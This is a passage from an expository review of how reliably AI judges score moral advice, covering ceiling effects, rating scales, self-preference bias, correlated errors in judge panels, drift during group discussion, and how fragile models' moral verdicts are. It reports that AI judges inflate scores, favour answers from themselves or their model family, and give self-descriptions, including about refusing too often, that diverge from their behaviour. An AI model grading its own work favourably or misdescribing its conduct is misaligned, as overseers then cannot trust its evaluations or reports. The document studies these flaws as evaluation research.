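No published study has established the cause for moral advice, but *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) usefully compares expert and AI scores in a related field, counselling. Fifteen counselling experts, 11 of them with at least ten years' experience, scored 18 simulated sessions in Japanese between an AI counsellor and an AI client with a problem at work. Four AI judges each scored the same sessions three times.

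The counsellors were meant to practise motivational interviewing, which helps clients find their own reasons to change. One was GPT-4-turbo with a one-line instruction to be supportive. The others, GPT-4-turbo again and Claude 3 Opus, followed a structured procedure that told them to reflect back what the client had said twice before each question. These are the average scores for overall quality, from 1 to 5:

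| Counsellor | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, one-line instruction | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo, structured | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Claude 3 Opus, structured | 3.25 | 4.69 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 4.53 |
| All sessions | 2.95 | 4.48 | 4.88 | 4.12 | 4.31 |

Gemini gave every session with Claude 3 Opus a perfect 5 all three times. Like the experts, it scored GPT-4-turbo higher with the structured procedure than without it, but the difference was 0.20, compared with the experts' 0.83. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored GPT-4-turbo higher without the procedure.

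Gemini, the judge with the highest average, also had the lowest reliability between runs. Its ICC for overall quality was 0.51, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.5, 0.81 for Fable 5 and 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.8. This is expected near the top of the scale, because when almost every session scores close to 5, a half-point change between runs is large compared with the differences between sessions.

The experts were an imperfect standard. The ICC was 0.25 for a single expert's overall score and about 0.84 for the panel's average. The experts had no joint training in using the scale and may have scored harshly as a group. Kiuchi and colleagues describe the experts' item as a summary of overall counsellor quality, whereas the AI judges used a rubric about the counsellor's attitude, with a 5 for consistent acceptance and empathy. That difference in wording may explain some of the gap.

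Leniency still looks like a large part of the explanation. The AI judges' explanations for their scores often cited a respectful tone, tidy structure and quick planning as strengths, while the experts criticized premature advice and shallow reflection of feelings. GPT-5.5's explanations sometimes mentioned formulaic wording and lack of depth, but its scores were still high. At maximum reasoning effort, the gap between the judges' overall scores and the experts' stayed about the same for GPT-5.5 and grew for Gemini and Claude.

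Easy cases also explain another result. One criterion was how well the counsellor softened "sustain talk", the client's arguments for leaving things as they are. All four AI judges scored this about 0.9 to 1.5 points higher than the experts did. But the simulated clients were so compliant that they hardly resisted, so the counsellor had little chance to show this skill. The experts also barely agreed with one another on this criterion, with an ICC of 0.03 for a single rater. A moral adviser could likewise score well without having its skill tested if the sister in the dilemma had already decided to do the sensible thing.

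On two of the remaining criteria, partnership with the client and encouraging talk of change, Claude Opus 4.8's averages were within 0.1 of the experts'. The same judge rated overall quality more than a point too high. A developer who had checked only its partnership scores would have missed that error.

### Changing the scale

Longer scales, which a developer might try when scores bunch at 5, did not improve agreement between human and AI raters in a study by Li and colleagues. Twelve graduate students and six AI models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and could use fractions on all of them. The ICC between the average human and average AI scores was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale.

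The scales ranked in the same order on the 25 items from MoralChoice, a collection of moral dilemmas, with agreement of 0.891, 0.843 and 0.857. Agreement this high is a reason not to dismiss AI ratings of moral questions. But Li and colleagues found exceptions to this order elsewhere, such as on open-ended questions, where the 0 to 10 scale did best. The advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is small, and agreement with 12 graduate students is at most evidence for the third of the four claims, the one about people's judgement.

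A longer scale may not remove the ceiling. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to general tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. On a scale of 0 to 5, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of 2,284 cases. On one set of difficult general questions, its average, converted to a percentage, was 97.4% on that scale. When only the scale was changed, the average was 93.3% on a scale of 0 to 10 and 93.9% on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

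The judge also seems biased towards certain numbers. When told to score from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which made good answers look mediocre. Averages from different scales are therefore hard to compare. The invented gap of 0.10 is 2.5% of the range from 1 to 5, less than the 4.1 points that Kim and colleagues produced by changing the scale alone.

### Other remedies and their costs

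When scores bunch near the top because the cases are easy, the natural remedy is to use harder ones. Flynn asked whether Tess's father can be damned for this purpose, calling the question a "ceiling discrimination probe", but one judge still gave Claude full marks. Hard moral cases take time to write, and thoughtful people tend to disagree about them, so there is less of a standard to check the judge against. Doing well on them may also be weak evidence of doing well on the ordinary questions that users ask most.

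Describing each point on the scale takes less work. For example, a developer could reserve a five for advice that deals with the strongest objection to it. Descriptions don't always spread the scores out, though. Kiuchi and colleagues gave the AI judges one for every point, and the overall scores still bunched together. A description can also make top scores more common. Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. This made scores more consistent across scales, but in most of their tests the judge used the maximum more often than when it had only a list of allowed scores.

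A checklist replaces the single rating with yes/no questions, such as whether the answer considers who would care for the mother. *MoReBench* (2025) scores moral reasoning this way. It tested AI judges on 100 sampled examples and compared their scores on the group of answers where each judge did worst. The best judge, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, scored 77.46% on F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly ticked criteria. *MoReBench* chose a model that scored 76.29% because it cost $1.91 to run instead of $156.12.

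Someone has to write the checklist's questions, and if every answer satisfies all of them, every score will again be at the top of the scale. Rewording the instruction to the judge may also change the results. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) names this as the main thing its checklist study did not measure. The judge in that study got 4.72% of its checks wrong, and the researchers expect a realistic checklist to produce more errors, because theirs mostly required spotting sentences repeated word for word.

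In forced pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and must pick the better one, so it can't give both a five. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a study of essay marking in which a small model's agreement with human marks, measured by a version of kappa, rose from 0.021 when it scored essays singly to 0.633 when it compared them. But a forced choice produces a winner even when the answers are equally good or equally bad. If the adviser beats the plain model on, say, 110 dilemmas out of 200, the developer still doesn't know whether either gave sound advice.

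Comparing systems in pairs also requires many more judgements as the number of systems grows. Scoring ten systems on 200 dilemmas takes 2,000 judgements, but comparing every pair takes 9,000. That number doubles if the developer shows each pair in both orders, which is a sensible precaution because AI judges can favour an answer for its position.

Reporting the full distribution takes almost no extra work. The invented developer could publish the counts of fives, fours and threes and the number of dilemmas on which both systems got a five. Readers would then see how few dilemmas the comparison depends on. The counts would reveal the ceiling effect, but they wouldn't recover any of the information lost to it.

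### A wide spread can still be wrong

Spreading scores out lets the judge separate one answer from another again, but it doesn't show that the judge is separating them by moral quality. A judge that scored advice by its length would also produce a wide spread and a clear ranking. In the counselling study, GPT-5.5 separated the two GPT-4-turbo counsellors by 0.47 points, more than twice as far as Gemini did, but preferred the one the experts thought worse.

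When a task has correct answers, researchers can check whether more varied ratings are more informative. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated their confidence in their own answers on a variety of tasks, and 37.3% of the ratings were a perfect 10. The ratings were better at separating right answers from wrong ones on tasks where they varied more. The hypothetical developer doesn't know which answer is right in the case of the sister and her brother, so even if the judge used the whole scale, the developer still couldn't tell what its scores were measuring.

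## Do AI judges favour their own answers, and do more judges help?

The hypothetical developer used one model both to write the advice and to score it. Such a judge may show self-preference, scoring its own answers, or those of its model family, higher than they deserve. A developer can try to avoid this by using a judge from another company or a panel of judges. Researchers have measured roughly how much each step helps, though mostly on tasks other than moral advice.

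### Telling bias from deserved preference

A model that rates its own answers highly may just write good answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, so most of that preference was deserved. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, but it was still slightly biased, because the other judges ranked its answers even lower.

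To measure the bias, a researcher therefore needs some independent measure of how good the answers are. The cleanest comes from tasks that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used instructions such as "no commas" and coding problems with automatic tests. They took the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed. Their measure is a ratio:

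self-preference = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

If a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of everybody else's, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that passes 30% of all failures, whoever wrote the answer, is lenient but doesn't favour itself, so its ratio is 1.

Programs can't check moral advice in this way, so the developer would need a substitute. Ansari and colleagues compare how different judges rank the same answer. They take the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote the answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, look for pairs of answers that are about equally good, such as two nearly identical explanations of how to clean a showerhead with a bag of vinegar. They check whether a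 model picks its own answer more often than a baseline built from other models' answers would predict.

Both substitutes rely on other AI judges to assess quality. Yang and colleagues treat two answers as equal when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on average, score them within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, and their groupings agreed with this method on 79.8% of pairs. This is decent support for the method, but neither substitute can detect a mistake that all the judges make.

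### Why a judge might prefer its own writing

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng gave one of the first demonstrations that AI judges favour their own answers. They found that language models could recognise their own output on tasks such as summarising news, and that models better at recognising it also favoured it more. Pombal and colleagues found the same link in their own tests.

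Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri suggested a simpler mechanism the same year. They found significant self-preference in GPT-4, and that AI judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, word by word. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model because it chose words to which it gave a high probability. On this account, a judge favours its own prose because that prose is the most familiar to it, and it doesn't need to recognise the prose as its own.

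A third possibility is shared taste, meaning that the same training shapes both what a model writes and what it rates highly. Suppose training has taught a model that people should always try a private conversation before going to the authorities. It will tell the sister to talk to her brother, and as a judge it will give that advice high marks. Rewriting the advice in another model's style would deal with recognition and familiarity but not with this preference, which is for the content.

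The evidence doesn't settle which mechanism matters most. Ansari and colleagues repeated part of their test with each answer's author named, and self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A judge can evidently favour its own answers without a label, though it might still recognise its own style.

### What the 2026 studies measured

Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models, each as both author and judge. On the coding problems, most of the judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest, at about 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures, which would make the denominator small and the ratio large. GPT-5's own mistakes may also have been harder to spot. To allow for that, the researchers grouped the answers by how difficult they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio was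 still between about 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

A model that misunderstood a problem while writing the code may misunderstand it the same way while marking. That would produce a high ratio even if the model didn't favour its own work. In a moral adviser, this would be no less worrying than favouritism, because an adviser that overlooked the mother's interests would overlook them again as a judge.

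The results were more mixed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against criteria that people wrote, many of which are matters of opinion. Six of the 12 judges favoured themselves, four were harder on themselves than on others, and two showed no clear tendency. GPT-5 added about 4 points out of 100 to its own score, after allowing for its general leniency. The judges were measured against a majority vote of five AI judges from different families, which probably hides part of the bias because the judges' own families were voting. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and moral advice probably has more in common with the first two.

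Ansari and colleagues tested newer models and found that every judge favoured its own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. The figure ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated patient consultations, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Self-preference varied little by medical specialty but a lot by judge.

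The judges' scores showed a different pattern from their rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5. The most likely explanation is that Terra scores all answers harshly, but its own less so. A developer who checked only whether a judge gave its own answers unusually high scores would not have flagged Terra. Doctors had not finished their blind review of the answers, so a judge that disagreed with the others about its own answer may sometimes have been right.

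Using another model from the adviser's family as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers, but models did judge answers from others in their family. Across 9,312 judgements, answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges.

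This study also shows that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is a misleading measure of bias, because the families' answers differ in quality. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not biased at all, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi were equally biased, at 7.6 points each.

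Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against people. Two annotators agreed about 266 of 400 pairs, and adjusting for their verdicts did not shrink the family effect. Adjusting for how familiar the text was to the judge cut the estimated effect by 61%. Judges gave each successive piece of a relative's text a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for an unrelated model's text. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the bias, since good text might also be more predictable. Pombal and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text, was less closely related to self-preference than self-recognition or answer length were. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Awuni and colleagues tested only open models that are old by 2026 standards.

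### Attempts to remove the bias

| Change to the evaluation | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding who wrote each answer | Ansari and colleagues | 1.24 places of bias with names hidden, 1.15 with names shown |
| Removing the rubric | Ansari and colleagues | 1.26 places, compared with 1.22 with the rubric |
| Using criteria that a program can check | Pombal and colleagues | Most judges still favoured themselves on coding |
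| Comparing answers on one quality at a time | Yang and colleagues | Bias fell by 31.5% on average, leaving about two-thirds |
| Taking a majority vote of five model families | Pombal and colleagues | Less bias than single judges showed, but still some |
| Dropping criteria on which judges disagree | Pombal and colleagues | Less bias |

The last remedy, dropping the criteria on which judges disagree, would suit moral advice badly because those criteria are likely to include the moral ones, such as whether the answer gives enough weight to the mother's wishes. The developer would get a fairer score for clarity and completeness, but it would leave out those moral criteria.

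Forced pairwise comparison can separate answers that all score a five, but Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than when judges marked criteria or gave scores. They suggest that judges recognise their own answers more easily when comparing them directly with a rival's. Using a more capable judge doesn't reliably reduce this bias either. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the more capable ones were often no less biased, and sometimes more.

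For the invented developer, self-preference casts more doubt on the adviser's average of 4.70 than on the 0.10 gap between the adviser and the plain model. The same model wrote both sets of answers, so a general bias toward its own work would raise both averages. The bonus might not cancel completely, because the advisory system lets the model criticise and revise its drafts, and each revision could move the text toward what that model scores highly. Pombal and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop when developers use a model's own judgements to improve it. If the developer compared its adviser with a competitor's, the bonus would not cancel at all. GPT-5's bonus of 4 points out of 100 would be worth 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 5.

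### How much nine judges are worth

The idea of correcting for one judge's bias by asking several goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters join, as long as each is right more often than not and they err independently. AI judges plainly meet the first condition on many tasks but do much worse on the second.

How much the second condition matters can be worked out. Let each judge's error have variance *v*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two judges' errors. Averaging *n* judges gives an error with variance

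*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Averaging *m* fully independent judges would give *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A panel of nine judges is as good as nine independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), but only as good as one if they all make the same mistakes (*r* = 1). For values in between, each added judge helps less than the last, and the panel is never better than 1/*r* independent judges.

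| Judges in the panel | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.20 | Worth if *r* = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. In a test where judges chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.440 and the nine were worth 1.99 votes.

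The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs. The best single judge got 71.8%, and Kohli's simulated panel of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns got about 94%. The nine real judges all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it appears.

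Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most closely correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth slightly less than the full panel of nine. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, excluding one method that Kohli found too unstable to rely on.

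Panels can still help. Kohli points to earlier work in which a panel of varied models beat the *average* judge, which matters to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best and has no correct answers to test them on. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth between four and six independent votes on the same items, so people make shared mistakes too. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and may be too high.

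Kohli did not test moral questions, and the calculation would be hard to repeat for moral advice because it requires the correlation between the judges' *errors*, and nobody can count errors without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Agreement between the judges' scores is easy to calculate, but it is evidence only of reliability. If errors about moral advice were as correlated as those in Kohli's second test, the three judges that Chao used for pastoral advice would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges.

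The formula can also understate a panel's error, because it covers only errors that vary from item to item. Suppose the judges are otherwise independent, but each overrates every answer by the same amount, *b*. The panel's average squared error is then *b*² + *v*/*m*. Adding judges shrinks *v*/*m* but leaves *b*² unchanged.

### Do AI judges see what people see?

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a hint that AI judges from different companies may share something that people lack. Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers, and the answers grouped into five traits. He then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated the replies, except that no judge rated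 a model from its own company. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

The trait of responsiveness covered how well a model adapts to the user, organises its answer and engages with the request. On this trait, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference remained after Contreras allowed for the length and formatting of the replies. A developer who used AI judges to check whether a model is as responsive as it claims would have found good support for the claim, though people's ratings gave it little.

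This evidence is suggestive at most. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) only in a single test, with no correction for the other traits examined, and Contreras says he can't rule out that all three sets of ratings reflect one common quality measured with noise. On the other four traits, the models' self-descriptions had little clear relation to either the judges' ratings or people's. The AI judges and the people agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the five traits and 0.59 on responsiveness. The study therefore shows that removing each company's judge from its own models doesn't guarantee that the remaining judges will agree with people, but not that AI judges in general side with models against people.

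### When the judges talk to each other

Judges on a panel can vote separately or discuss the case first. Discussion might correct mistakes, for instance if only one judge noticed that the brother is the mother's main carer. But it removes whatever independence the judges had. The invented adviser relies on such discussion.

Discussion can change a model's moral verdict. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good in a set of standard dilemmas. Each model did this alone, and then in groups of two or three copies of itself that talked for six rounds. When the dilemma involved harming somebody directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, every model's ratings rose in groups. The researchers estimated that the odds of a higher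 rating were about 1.8 times as great in groups as alone. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch.

Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because people in groups pay more attention to the consequences. The models' shift instead came with less weight on moral rules in some cases and greater impartiality between strangers and friends in others. Keshmirian and colleagues add that the instructions and the mix of models in a group can strengthen or weaken the effect.

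A utilitarian might welcome the shift and a Kantian would not, so calling it an error requires a view about which theory is right. The problem for a developer is that copies of one model gave different verdicts on the same dilemma depending on whether they had discussed it. These groups rated dilemmas, not advice, but a panel of judges that discusses its scores could plausibly drift in the same way, and the drift would then look like the result of careful deliberation.

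Facts can also get lost when models discuss a case. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the important facts of a case among several copies of one model, gave the copies opposing views and let them talk for three rounds. The 710 ethical cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. By the last round, replies from GPT-4.1 groups contained only 35% to 47% of the important facts, depending on which copies could talk to each other. Replies from Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 groups contained 77% to 78%. A model may take a fact into account without repeating it, so these figures could overstate the loss. Wan and colleagues also found that the groups' final positions stayed close to those the underlying model already tended to take, which is disappointing for an exchange of views.

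How often judges agree depends heavily on the rules of their discussion. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing the people affected by a dilemma reached full consensus in 6% of debates when they argued for three rounds over a fixed list of actions. When they received a single proposal that combined the changes each had asked for, and could only accept or reject it, they reached full consensus in 95.1%. The second procedure may well produce better compromises, since the proposals included nearly all the requested changes. But readers who don't know which procedure a developer used can learn very little from being told that the judges reached consensus.

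### What a judge from another family leaves in place

Using an unrelated judge removes the bonus a model gives to its own answers and those of related models. This is worth doing because the bonus is often large enough to change a ranking and switching judges takes little effort. An unrelated judge may also catch mistakes peculiar to one model family. On Kohli's sentence task, however, pairing judges from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors by only about a tenth. The difference was larger, though still modest, when judges chose the better of two answers.

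What remains could include moral assumptions that all current models share. None of these studies measured how common or serious such assumptions are, but there are reasons to expect some. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers use similar training data or train one model on another's output. Kohli cites work from 2025 that found that models from different families give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

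Suppose every current model gives too little weight to people who are discussed in a conversation but take no part in it. The adviser would then tend to neglect the mother, whose money is being spent, in favour of the sister who is asking and the brother she is worried about. Nine judges from seven companies would neglect her too and give the advice a five. The models might instead share a correct assumption, and the advice might deserve its five, but the panel's scores would be the same in both cases. Adding a tenth judge with the same assumption would not reveal the difference, though a caseworker who has dealt with the financial abuse of elderly people might notice it.

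## Do AI judges notice when moral advice gets worse?

A developer can find out what a judge responds to by changing the advice and checking whether the score changes. Suppose a woman tells a colleague in confidence that she is seriously ill. Their manager doesn't know and is about to give her a demanding project, so the colleague asks an AI adviser what to do. The adviser explains that the manager could probably lighten her workload and ends with "Ask her before you tell the manager."

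The developer makes two edits to that last sentence and has the judge score each version for moral soundness.

| Version | Last sentence | What a valid judge should do | What a judge of fluency would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone edit | "Do please ask her first, before you say anything to the manager." | Give the same score as before | Perhaps raise the score, for warmth |
| Order edit | "Tell the manager before you ask her." | Lower the score | Give the same score as before |

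The order edit takes the decision away from the woman, because the manager already knows by the time anyone asks her. But it uses the same seven words as the original and reads just as well, so a judge that scores only fluency has no reason to mark it down. The developer could not have told from the original's score of five alone whether the judge was scoring the moral advice or only its fluency.

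Deciding that an edit makes advice worse takes moral judgement. If the woman drives a school bus and her illness causes blackouts, telling the manager first may be right. Tone edits can also change the advice itself. "You could perhaps ask her first" is gentler than the original, but it turns an instruction into an option, so a good judge might reasonably score it lower.

### Invariance and sensitivity

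Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two measures for this kind of test:

*S* = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it

*R* = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should change it

*S* is the judge's invariance and *R* is its sensitivity. A valid judge needs both to be close to 1.

A developer can't rely on *S* or *R* alone, because a useless judge can get a perfect score on either one. A judge that gives every answer a five never changes its verdict, so its *S* is 1 and its *R* is 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. Neither judge considers what the advice recommends. Averaging the two figures doesn't help, since both judges get 0.5.

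Chen and colleagues also prove that any combination of the two figures is possible. A judge that completely ignores length, formatting and politeness could still miss any number of reversals of the advice. Most earlier tests of AI judges looked for unwanted reactions to features like these, so they measured invariance but not sensitivity.

The formula for *R* counts a score change in either direction, so a judge that raised its score when the advice became "Tell the manager before you ask her" would count as sensitive. A developer should therefore also check whether the score rose or fell.

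### A test on overstated scientific claims

Chen and colleagues measured both figures for seven judges assessing whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, an edit could extend a claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin to all basins, or remove "may" and add "substantially and consistently". The harmless edits changed the formatting, the order of clauses or the formality of the language.

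The models that wrote and checked the edits came from different families than the judges. Three annotators then read each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original, and decided which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. Any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim, and 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless. They dropped two kinds of harmless edit, both of which lengthened the sentence, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the extra words changed the claim.

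A judge that changes its verdict readily will have a higher *R* and a lower *S*, so comparing judges at their usual settings would be unfair. The researchers asked each judge for a grade and set the cut-off between verdicts so that every judge had an *S* of at least 0.90. On average, *S* was 0.945 and *R* was 0.319. The judges kept their verdict after about 19 in 20 harmless edits, but also after about two in three edits that should have changed it.

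These judges noticed some overstatements, since they changed their verdict nearly six times as often after an overstatement as after a harmless edit. Their sensitivity varied widely, from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

A single accuracy figure could hide this weakness. Suppose a developer tested a judge with these average figures on 90 harmless edits and 10 harmful ones. It would respond correctly about 88 times out of 100:

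90 × 0.945 + 10 × 0.319 ≈ 88

The judge that gives everything a five would be correct 90 times.

The judges were better at detecting when a claim covered more cases (*R* = 0.383) than when it became more confident (0.262). They were worst at detecting the removal of a cautious word such as "may", which changed their verdicts only 21% of the time. The same kind of edit to moral advice would turn "She probably won't mind if the manager knows" into "She won't mind if the manager knows". The colleague might act on the second sentence without asking her.

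But the study tested scientific claims, so applying its results to moral advice is an inference. The annotators could compare each claim with the evidence, whereas the order edit comes with nothing that shows it is wrong. That could make moral errors harder for a judge to detect. However, telling the manager first is a more conspicuous change than a missing "may", so a judge that overlooks the missing word might well catch the change in order. Chen and colleagues say that they tested four domains, but they don't name them or give separate results, so their figures don't show how much sensitivity varies between subjects.

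### What surface features can predict

Developers often validate a judge by checking that it agrees with the labels in a public dataset. Chen and colleagues tested how well simple programs could reproduce the labels in five such datasets using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Four of the datasets label which of two answers is better. On these, the programs chose the answer labelled better 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

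The highest figure, 67.4%, was for MT-Bench, where the labels are people's votes, which may partly reflect a preference for length or layout. An attempt to remove the advantage of long answers from another dataset, RewardBench, went too far, and always choosing the shorter answer is now right 59.7% of the time. The programs did little better than chance on the fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, which rates answers one at a time.

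If a judge agrees with MT-Bench's labels 68% of the time, the developer has almost no evidence that the judge understood the answers. Agreement of 90% would be much harder to explain by surface features alone. Even then, the dataset may contain few pairs like the two versions of the advice about the ill woman. Those versions have the same length, punctuation and words, so programs like these could hardly tell them apart.

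### How stable are models' moral verdicts?

When an AI judge scores advice for moral soundness, it gives a moral verdict in response to a prompt. Research on what changes models' moral verdicts is therefore relevant, even if the models were judging people's behaviour instead of advice.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The researchers then changed how each story was told or how they asked for the verdict.

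| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question asked three times) | 8.3% of cases had at least one different verdict |
| A trivial detail, or one sentence added or removed | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as that everyone supports the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The model explains itself before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation | 22.5% |
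| The model gives free advice with no list of verdicts | 55.0% |

The models changed their verdicts no more often when trivial details changed than when the story stayed the same. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and found that all of them kept the central conflict, so most of these verdicts look like they should have stayed the same. But part of the effect could be reasonable, since a person telling their own story may leave out the other side.

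The 55% figure is less certain because another model had to translate the free-form advice into one of the standard verdicts. When two people did the same for a sample, they agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the apparent changes probably come from the translation.

In one story, a man tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," those three models blamed him instead. His actions were the same in both versions, though his confidence might be weak evidence about his attitude.

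Verdicts changed more often in close cases. When a model originally found no one at fault, edits to the story changed its verdict 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it originally blamed the other party. Thoughtful people might also change their minds about the tea case. The main models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may change their verdicts less often, though four models built to reason at length still changed 19.4% of theirs.

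The results on how the judge is asked matter most for the invented developer, who has to choose whether to put the rubric in the system prompt and whether to have the judge explain its score before giving it. If scores behave like these verdicts, either choice could change a fair number of scores even when the advice stays the same. Using the same format for the adviser and the plain model would make their comparison fairer, but it wouldn't show which format produces the right scores.

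### Irrelevant emotion and relevant context

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional stories before moral questions. The stories were unrelated to the questions and described things like a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. When one option was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose it.

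That result, the most dramatic, comes from a very small model. Three of the four models tested had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The fourth, OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, showed no statistically significant shift in most of the tests that asked it to judge other people's behaviour. A developer using a small, cheap judge has more reason to worry about this than one using a large model.

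Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, found that newer models were considerably steadier. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then asked again after adding distractions, including the stories Shaw and colleagues had used. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the closest match. The average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models, while lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69.

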